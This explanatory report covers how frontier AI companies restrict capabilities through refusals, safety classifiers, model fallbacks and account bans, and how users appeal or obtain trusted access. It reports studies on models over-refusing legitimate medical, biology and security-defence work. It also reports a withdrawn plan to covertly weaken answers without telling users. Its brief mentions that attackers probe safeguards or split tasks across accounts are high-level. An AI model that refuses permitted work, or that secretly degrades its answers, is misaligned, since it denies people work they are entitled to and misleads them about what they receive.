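# Appeals and Trusted Access for Restricted Frontier AI Capabilities

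## How access to frontier AI capabilities is restricted

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time, and the companies that run them restrict who can use some of their capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both limit the help their models give with cyberattacks and biological weapons. These limits also block people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as a bank's security team testing its own systems or a laboratory working on a vaccine. Both companies therefore run trusted access programmes, which loosen the limits for people and organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked. A blocked user can apply to such a programme, appeal against a decision, or report a mistake, but which of these can help depends on the kind of restriction.

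### Dual-use requests

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers need almost the same knowledge, because both have to find a weakness before they can fix or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. The request could come from a programmer who plans to patch the flaws or from someone looking for a way into a system, and the word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code.

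The standard example of dual-use knowledge in biology comes from live vaccines. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so advice on growing it well is useful both to vaccine makers and to people who want to cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. AI models have made such cases more pressing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced two closely related models, describes a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic's models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, without being trained for the task. The company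 took the result as both a promise for gene therapy and a warning about the design of dangerous viruses.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to make the finished model unlearn a subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes these methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). But a model needs knowledge of pathogens to help with vaccines, and it can sometimes infer what was removed from what remains. Developers more commonly leave the ability in place and control its use.

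### Five kinds of restriction

In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, without a person or separate program taking part in the decision. Developers train the model on examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining them. The refusal reaches the user as an ordinary reply. OpenAI reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that when it asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a tool to get past a Mac's password store and decrypt Chrome's cookies, the model replied that it could not provide the code.

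A safety classifier is a smaller system, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers and can stop either one. The company writes rules for what the classifier should catch and trains it on them, and the classifier then applies them automatically. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifier on Claude checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger it. OpenAI may first show users a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and then, if the answer fails them, the words "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says such a notice does not mean it has found a breach of its policies. Software developers who call Claude through the API, the interface for using a model from one's own programs, receive a stop reason in the returned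 data.

A model's refusal and a classifier's block can look much the same to a user, but removing one does not remove the other. OpenAI measured this with requests about chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and similar offensive techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with the outside safeguards removed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the resistance to these requests therefore came from the model's training, and switching off the classifiers helped defenders very little. The test used advanced scenarios, so the figures do not apply to code review or malware analysis, where OpenAI acknowledges that the outside safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

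When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic often has a less capable model answer it instead, which is called a fallback or downgrade. On the current Fable models, the most capable that Anthropic offers to the general public, blocked biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic chooses the subjects and substitute models in advance, and the switch is automatic. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off switching, in which case the conversation pauses at the block. API customers get no fallback unless they set one up. Anthropic argues that an answer from a good model is better than no answer. A fallback does not always produce an answer, however, because the Opus models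 have their own safeguards, and requests that try to extract a model's private reasoning get no fallback. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user decides whether to switch, and can click a button to retry with a faster, less capable model while the extra check runs.

Account restrictions can affect more than the request that triggered them. If a user sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, the company may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever its subject. A more severe restriction is described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, according to which the company's systems can temporarily revoke an API customer's access to a model once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer organisation labels its traffic with a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after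 human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, whose programs then receive an error with the code "cyber_policy". Customers with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers, can get the same code when a safeguard stops a single request, so they cannot tell from the code alone whether they have lost one answer or their access to the model.

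Individual subscribers may receive warnings by email. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a paying Codex user complained that a warning did not include enough information to identify the activity that triggered it, so the user could not tell what to contest. Only the user's side is public, and the warning may have been justified.

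Finally, a company can withhold a model from the public. Management decides this before customers make any requests, so ordinary customers see no notice that a request has been blocked. OpenAI lists "No access" against its specialised cybersecurity models for anyone outside the highest tier of its programme. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with the full safeguards, but limited Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

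Companies sometimes withhold a model only temporarily. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI now lists GPT-6 Astra for ordinary customers, with standard safeguards. Governments can also order a company to restrict access. Three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both under a US government directive. It later brought Fable 5 back with an improved classifier, as it described in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

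### Three remedies

The simplest step for a blocked user is to report a false positive, a legitimate request that a safeguard has treated as harmful. Claude users can do this by clicking "Send feedback", and Anthropic says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. OpenAI offers a thumbs-down control on individual answers but warns that using it will not immediately lift extra checks on an account. Users who send a report should not expect a ruling on their case or quick relief. Any benefit comes later, through a better classifier, for everyone who asks similar questions. Anthropic made a general improvement of this kind in August 2026, and questions about symptoms or laboratory results now trigger far fewer fallbacks. The company consulted experts for the update, but it is unclear how much users' reports contributed.

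An appeal is a request for the company to review and reverse a decision it has already made about a user, an account or an application. Appeals are most useful to API customers whose access has been suspended. OpenAI's restriction lasts seven days, and customers who think it is mistaken and need access sooner can contact support. Users have less to appeal when a classifier blocks a single message, although OpenAI invites them to contact support if the classifier repeatedly blocks clearly harmless or authorised work. A successful appeal restores the user's previous access but does not change the rules, so the same work may trigger the same safeguard again.

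An applicant for trusted access asks the company to change the rules for their future use. The change is usually narrow. Approval under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about virology is subject to the same biology classifier as any other customer. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* directs life science organisations to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. For a model that the company withholds from the public, an application is the only one of the three remedies that can work, because no safeguard has wrongly blocked the user and the company has made no decision about the user to reverse. An application may also be the only practical way to get past a model's own refusals, if the programme includes a version with different training, as OpenAI's does.

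In practice, appeals and trusted access overlap. When OpenAI's safeguards affected accounts using an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the company told users in *Cyber Safety* that they could regain access to the model by joining its trusted access programme. Applying served the same purpose as an appeal, but nobody had to establish whether the account had been wrongly flagged. OpenAI acknowledged that joining would not suit everyone, and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

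### Why companies check the user as well as the request

A safeguard based only on a request's wording must give the same answer to everyone who sends that request. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that queries that are beneficial in the hands of security professionals and biologists could be dangerous in the hands of attackers. Attackers can exploit this limitation by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they can also split the task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

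A company can guard against misuse by blocking more requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Even after the August update, Anthropic considered the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Axios found that many security defenders across the industry were also meeting high refusal rates. Better classifiers block fewer plainly harmless questions, but they cannot distinguish between two people who send the identical request for opposite reasons. To do that, the company needs information from outside the conversation.

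OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends not only on the model but also on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. It therefore uses know-your-customer checks, modelled on those of banks, to verify a user's identity and purpose before providing service. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity verification as an experimental or proposed safeguard for biology; about six months later OpenAI was using it for cybersecurity.

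The Forum wanted such checks partly to deter misuse, since a person whose name is attached to a request has more to lose. It also noted that verification slows people down, intrudes on their privacy, may shut out legitimate users who need to stay anonymous, and can be defeated with a stolen identity. Verifying who someone is also doesn't establish what they intend, so approved users always face some restrictions. Anthropic's programme for security professionals, for example, forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default requires participants to let the company retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

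Checking users also gives OpenAI a power that is in tension with its stated aims. In April 2026, it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promised clear, objective criteria. But when granting access, it now considers factors including the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Assessing this requires judging how useful an applicant is to others, which cannot be determined from an identity document.

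### Chronology

- **2025:** OpenAI introduces its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic unveils Project Glasswing, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Joins Forces With Amazon, Microsoft, Apple on Cyber Defense AI* (2026).
- **14 April 2026:** OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber and further access tiers.
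- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- **10 August 2026:** OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic divides its Cyber Verification Program into Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

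## Finding out why a request was blocked or downgraded

A user can usually work out which safeguard blocked or downgraded a request, often from the on-screen notice alone. If the notice isn't enough, the user can check the data returned with the answer, or send a harmless request next and see how the service treats it.

### Telling the restrictions apart

| What the user sees | Likely cause | How to check |
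|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reply that declines the task | The model's own refusal | No safety notice appears and the model label is unchanged |
| A Claude API response with the stop reason "refusal" | A classifier block | Read the category field, for example "cyber" or "bio" |
| An answer from an Opus model when the user chose Fable | A fallback | Look for the switch notice, or the "model" field in the API |
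| "This content can't be shown" in an OpenAI product | A safety check on one answer | An unrelated request goes through normally |
| Extra OpenAI checks on unrelated, harmless requests | An account-level restriction | The checks continue whatever the subject |
| The error "cyber_policy" from OpenAI's API | Suspended access or, under zero data retention, possibly a single stopped request | A harmless request also fails if OpenAI has suspended access |

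Developers can easily miss a classifier block because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, it arrives as a successful response. A program that checks only for errors won't detect it, and a batch job will list the blocked item as a success. According to an earlier Anthropic billing guide, the model's own refusals could also carry the stop reason "refusal", so the category is better evidence of a classifier block than the stop reason alone.

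Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, plus a general one for other policy areas. The category field is blank when a block fits none of these. Testing software may also label the block differently. In Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its stop reason is "content_filter".

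When a fallback occurs, the API response contains a marker with the category and the names of the model that declined and the model that took over. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send further turns of that conversation straight to the substitute. Those answers carry no marker because no model declined them, so a developer who counts only markers will undercount the substitute's answers. The "model" field correctly identifies the model that answered in both cases.

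People who use the Claude apps can make blocks easier to see by turning off "Switch models when a message is flagged" under Settings and Capabilities. A user who suspects an attached file caused the block can then resend the message without it. Returning to Fable after a fallback often triggers another one because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Security professionals who have an approval can check which workspace they are in, because an approval covers one organisation ID and does not carry over to a personal workspace, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

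Account-level restrictions are harder to diagnose. OpenAI says that activity in Codex can trigger extra checks in ChatGPT on the same account, and that new risky activity can prolong them, so repeating a flagged request may make the checks last longer. In the forum thread about the unexplained Codex warning, the user had been doing "normal HTML and CSS work". A reply suggested that an automated system had mistaken this work for misuse, but added that only a manual review could confirm the cause.

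Whatever the restriction, the user should write down the details at once. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who contact support for the exact wording of the notice, the model and product, the date and time with the time zone, the request ID if there is one, a short description of the task, and the workspace name. It asks them to leave out passwords and proprietary data. Claude API customers should also save the category and the "model" field. The time and platform matter because safeguards change while the model's name stays the same. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the new version reached its own apps and platform before Amazon Bedrock and other cloud services, so for a while the same question could be treated differently on different platforms.

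### How Anthropic built and revised its biology classifier

Anthropic calls the written rules behind its biology classifier a constitution. The rules cover both what to allow and what to block, and the company develops the classifier's training data from them. The trained classifier separates clearly harmless biology requests from harmful and dual-use ones.

Anthropic deliberately leaves a safety margin around dual-use content, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. A wider margin makes a dangerous request less likely to get through, but it also blocks more harmless ones. The near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch was a very wide margin. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

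For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the rules and described permitted uses in detail. It consulted experts on the changes, then prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research while allowing more of the other requests. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

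Anthropic does not count these remaining blocks as false positives, although a blocked scientist would. The company counts a false positive only when the classifier stops something outside the scope of its rules. Dual-use research is within that scope, so when a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate virology question and gets a fallback, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended. Helping that researcher would require changing the rules rather than training the classifier better.

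### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, the figure was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These measures differ because a drop in all fallbacks could include dual-use requests that the classifier used to catch.

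In the same announcement, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. It attributes part of the improvement to a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. The figure therefore reflects both better recognition and looser rules. The improvement helps people who check code for flaws, but it does little for penetration testers, because requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to Opus models.

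Both percentages describe a change from an unpublished starting point, so they do not show what share of legitimate requests the classifier stops or what share of harmful ones it misses. When Fable 5 launched, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quoted the company as saying that the model handled 95% of cases without rerouting. That figure does not provide either share, because it covers all cases, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology or hacking.

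Anthropic's billing policy suggests that false positives are less common for biology requests than for cybersecurity requests. The company charges API customers for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards and applies in areas where false positives were low as of September 2026, which did not include cybersecurity. Anthropic gives no false-positive rates. A biologist whose request is blocked by mistake may still have to pay for it.

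An example with invented numbers shows why the missing rate matters. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others. It then stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. The share of stopped requests that are harmful is

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

Roughly 99 of every 100 people this classifier stops have done nothing wrong, although it looks 99% accurate by either measure. This happens because the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is very low. With so many legitimate requests, even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

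Now suppose the developer cuts the error rate by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, and the classifier still catches 99 harmful requests. It then blocks only about 1,500 legitimate requests, and the harmful share of blocked requests rises to about 6%. If the error rate had started at 10%, the same 85% cut would have reduced the number of wrongly blocked requests from about 100,000 to about 15,000. A reader who knows only the percentage cut can't tell which case applies. In every case, a block alone is weak evidence against the person who sent the request.

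### Independent measurements of wrongful refusals

Outside researchers have measured error rates directly by sending models requests they knew were legitimate. Their results apply to the questions they chose, which are usually harder or more sensitive than everyday requests.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, ranging from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They most often refused requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%. They refused no requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared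 with 11.2% of prompts without them.

Claiming authority did not help. Prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers retried the same tasks without the phrases, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. The study is a poor guide to current refusal rates because the models are old and the researchers counted vague advice as refusal.

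*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent data, from biology. It contains 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same task with a different target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. If a model refuses one prompt in a set and answers another, the target must be the reason. The researchers gave every prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, before Fable 5 existed.

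| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, dual-use target | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |

The last column shows how well a model separates the two groups. Anthropic's refusals of harmless work more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, with no gain on dual-use targets, where the older model already refused everything. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in similar terms, which led the researchers to suspect a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. A large difference isn't always desirable, because the dual-use prompts described legitimate research, and a scientist with a good reason to ask would count some of those refusals as errors too. A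 low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Mistral Large 3 refused once in 75 attempts on a separate set of prompts that any careful model should refuse.

In July 2026, before the biology update, Fable 5 refused many biomedical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of 1,122 cases that asked for a rare disease diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. Difficulty was not the reason, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

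The researchers tried to find out what triggered the blocks on rare diseases. When they removed the sentence that cast the model as a doctor's assistant, 90.7% of the refused cases were still refused. The type of disease mattered more. Cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children were refused almost every time, and cases of adult autoimmune diseases much less often. Even so, the classifier was inconsistent, allowing two cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, but blocking a third from the same collection. Anthropic's August update aimed to unblock this sort of clinical question, so the rates probably no longer hold, but repeating the test would show how much the update changed.

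Other models refuse medical questions much less often. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions in nine languages to four OpenAI and Google models and found explicit refusals in at most 0.44% of each model's 3,600 answers. Refusals can also obstruct protective work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 18 of 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences.

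### The dispute over undisclosed downgrades

All of these measurements depend on knowing which model answered, and companies have not always made that obvious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints after OpenAI began moving emotionally or legally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a more conservative model. In February 2026, a Codex subscriber who noticed that the tool was slower and felt different turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber asked about it in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's documented practice of rerouting suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. Users could see the switch in request logs, but most versions of Codex did not get on-screen notices until days later. OpenAI has since promised not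 to switch models silently, but the promise covers only Codex's retry button.

Anthropic's dispute was sharper because the company had planned the concealment. Fable 5's fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity were visible from the start. But in the system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic announced hidden safeguards for requests about building frontier AI models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

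Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball described it as "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. Some press coverage suggested that biologists might face hidden rerouting, which was never the plan.

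Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and released sooner. The point about probing is sound, since attackers can use every notice to work out what to try next. But users can't report a mistake they can't see, so nobody outside the company could have checked the claim about false positives. Requests in this category now fall back visibly, currently to Opus 5.

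### What a downgrade does to research results

If a researcher publishes a score for Fable 5 without knowing that Opus answered some of the questions, the score reflects a mixture of two models. The error is largest in biology and security, because the classifier picks out those subjects. Another researcher who repeats the experiment after a classifier update will get a different mixture under the same model name.

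*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in the model's first days, the testing company Vals AI scored it twice on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when every block counted as a failure. Anthropic had disclosed these fallbacks, but testers who used Claude Code still had to search separate log entries to find out which model had done what.

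Telling a developer that a request was downgraded does not guarantee that everyone downstream will know. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of AI agents that write code, Fable 5 alone handled 72.4% of the trials, Opus 4.8 alone handled 12.9%, and both models contributed to the rest. The researchers knew this because they had set up the fallback and examined the records, but the agent received no indication of a change. Default settings can also mislead researchers. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of a substitute model in 1,945 refusals and treated this as a departure from Anthropic's description of the product, although the API has no fallback by default.

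Hidden changes to a model's behaviour are worse for research than hidden substitutions, because a substitution leaves a different model name in the logs. Under Anthropic's abandoned plan, Fable 5 would have written the weakened answers, so the name would have been correct and the customer's logs might not have revealed the problem. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people, warns that invisible guardrails can keep a simulated person from showing the behaviour under study.

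Researchers can protect themselves against ordinary fallbacks. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) recommends recording the exact model version or the date of access, because one product name can cover several versions. When fallbacks are possible, the record also has to include the model that answered each request. Researchers can also follow Vals AI and publish two scores, one with the substitute model's answers and one without. Old results may still be impossible to repeat. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody outside a company can run a closed model again after the company retires it, whereas anyone with enough computing power can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public.

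## Appealing to the company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let people appeal an account suspension. Other decisions are harder to contest. When a classifier blocks a single request, the user can usually only send feedback, and people who apply to OpenAI for trusted access as individuals cannot appeal a rejection.

### Where to send an appeal

| Decision | Route | Reply time the company gives |
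|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans an account | Appeal form, after logging in with the banned account | None |
| Anthropic puts an organisation on hold | "Request a review" on the restricted account screen | None |
| OpenAI deactivates an account or sends a warning | Link in the notification email, or the online appeal form | None |
| Google disables a Google Account | "Start Appeal", after signing in | None |
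| Google suspends a Cloud project | "Request an appeal" in the Cloud console | Two business days in most cases |
| An identity check fails at Anthropic | Further attempts, then a help form | None |
| A user misses OpenAI's age check | Reactivation link, or Support | A few days |
| OpenAI turns down an individual for trusted access | No appeal; another attempt only if the website offers one | None |
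| Anthropic turns down an application for cybersecurity access | A new application after seven days | Depends on the tier |
| A classifier blocks one request | Feedback; approved cybersecurity users can ask for a review | None |

Banned Claude users have to log in to reach the appeal form, so they should not delete their account first. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate, but warns that replies are currently slower than normal. Free, Pro and Max users can export their data from the same screen, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. To dispute a warning, a user has to send an email. A warning to an API customer reflects activity across the whole account, so the person writing the email may first have to find out what colleagues or end users sent.

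OpenAI prefers people to appeal through the link in its notification email, which directs the case to the right place. It asks for the user ID and organisation ID, the context of the user's activity, and any steps taken to fix the problem. If users suspect that someone broke into their account, it also asks for the dates and, for any charges they don't recognise, the amounts and the last four digits of the card. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* sets out the same procedure for warnings.

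OpenAI promises little about the review itself. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it says it "may" give reasons for a decision and "may" reassess it in light of new information. It does promise to reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI uses automated tools and human reviewers but doesn't guarantee that a person will decide every appeal. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending manifestly unfounded notices.

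A disabled Google Account locks its owner out of all Google services and any other websites they enter through "Sign in with Google". Google's *Your account is disabled* tells owners to sign in, read the explanation and select "Start Appeal". For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals and closes any later ones. A reviewer considers the second appeal with any new information, so it makes sense to put the full case in the first and keep the second for evidence that turns up later. If the appeal fails and the owner does nothing more, Google disables the account permanently and considers it for deletion. Owners can sometimes download their data, but not after certain violations, such as account hijacking.

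Developers who use Gemini through a Google Cloud project have a separate appeal route, which only the project owner can use. Google Cloud asks the owner for the billing account ID and asks what caused the problem, what they have done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional, and whether the project was compromised. Google's *Policy violations FAQ* also invites customers to give a business justification if an algorithm flagged their deliberate, legitimate activity as malicious. A team member reviews the appeal, and Google aims to reply within two business days in most cases.

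Some customers wait much longer, sometimes up to three weeks, according to *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, a May 2026 post by Google community manager ErikaB. She warned customers not to file duplicate appeals, which can reset their place in the queue. *Project gen-lang-client-03853879.. suspended for unnamed ToS violation, 18+ days unanswered* (2026) describes a July suspension in which the developer filed a second appeal after nine days without an answer, which may have lengthened the wait.

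None of the three companies explains in its appeal instructions whether a subscription keeps running during an appeal, or whether a user who wins gets any money back. An appeal should therefore ask for a refund or credit.

### Failed checks, blocked requests and refused applications

Users who fail Anthropic's identity check get several attempts and can usually pass by retaking the photo in better light or using a different document, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. If those attempts fail, they can ask for help through a form. Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. If Anthropic bans an account after the check, the user must use the ordinary appeal form instead.

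OpenAI may deactivate the account of a user who doesn't prove their age in time. OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* directs these users to a reactivation link, which Support can resend. Users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to complete the check. Users in Italy have 60 days to verify their age before OpenAI disables their account.

The identity check for Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, gives applicants much less recourse. OpenAI says Support cannot override a refusal, grant access or give details of the checks behind the result. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that Persona had accepted their identity but OpenAI's website still listed them as unverified or ineligible. The website prompted them to retry, but a support agent wrote that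 the programme "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher suspected a bug but, without a reason for the result, could not tell whether it was a bug or a refusal. OpenAI's current guidance allows another attempt if the website offers one.

OpenAI removed access from some individuals in Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two tiers, when it corrected a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and called the problem "our error", but the people affected had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

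Approved users have better options when a safeguard blocks a single request. In a September 2026 email to a member of its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic described a form for escalating false positives, and said its team reviews the specific block. Members should first confirm that they are using the approved organisation ID and that their approval covers the work. Daybreak users can contact OpenAI Support if a safeguard blocks a clearly defensive request. They should give the usual details of the block and explain whether they own the system or have permission to test it, but leave out exploit targets and other people's confidential data.

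The company may suggest that people without approval apply for access instead of offering them a review. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically in the version control tool Git. The block notice pointed to the Cyber Verification Program's application form. Applying could help a security professional, but it is a lot of trouble for someone with one question about Git.

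For the Gemini API, Google's *Additional usage policies* allows authorised staff to confirm or correct an automated flag, but does not give customers a way to request this. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to monitor abuse, so staff may no longer have them if a customer complains after that.

### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The two ratios are

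398,000 ÷ 11,400,000 ≈ 3.5% appeals per ban

42,000 ÷ 398,000 ≈ 10.6% reversals per appeal.

The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The late 2025 figures for appeals and reversals come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, on the campaign website No AI Lockout, which repeats Anthropic's numbers.

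| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In early 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic published these figures without an explanation. More mistaken bans would raise the success rate, but so would more careful reviewers or better-argued appeals. The totals also include bans unrelated to security or biology, such as those for opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't show how often security professionals or biologists are banned or win their appeals.

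Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of its bans in the latest period, but the share that were wrong could be much higher because most banned users never appealed. Some were presumably spammers who would rather open another account than appeal. Others may have given up or never found the form. Assuming reviewers made no mistakes, the published figures are compatible with 42,000 wrongful bans if every uncontested ban was correct, and with about 1.2 million if uncontested bans were wrong as often as contested ones.

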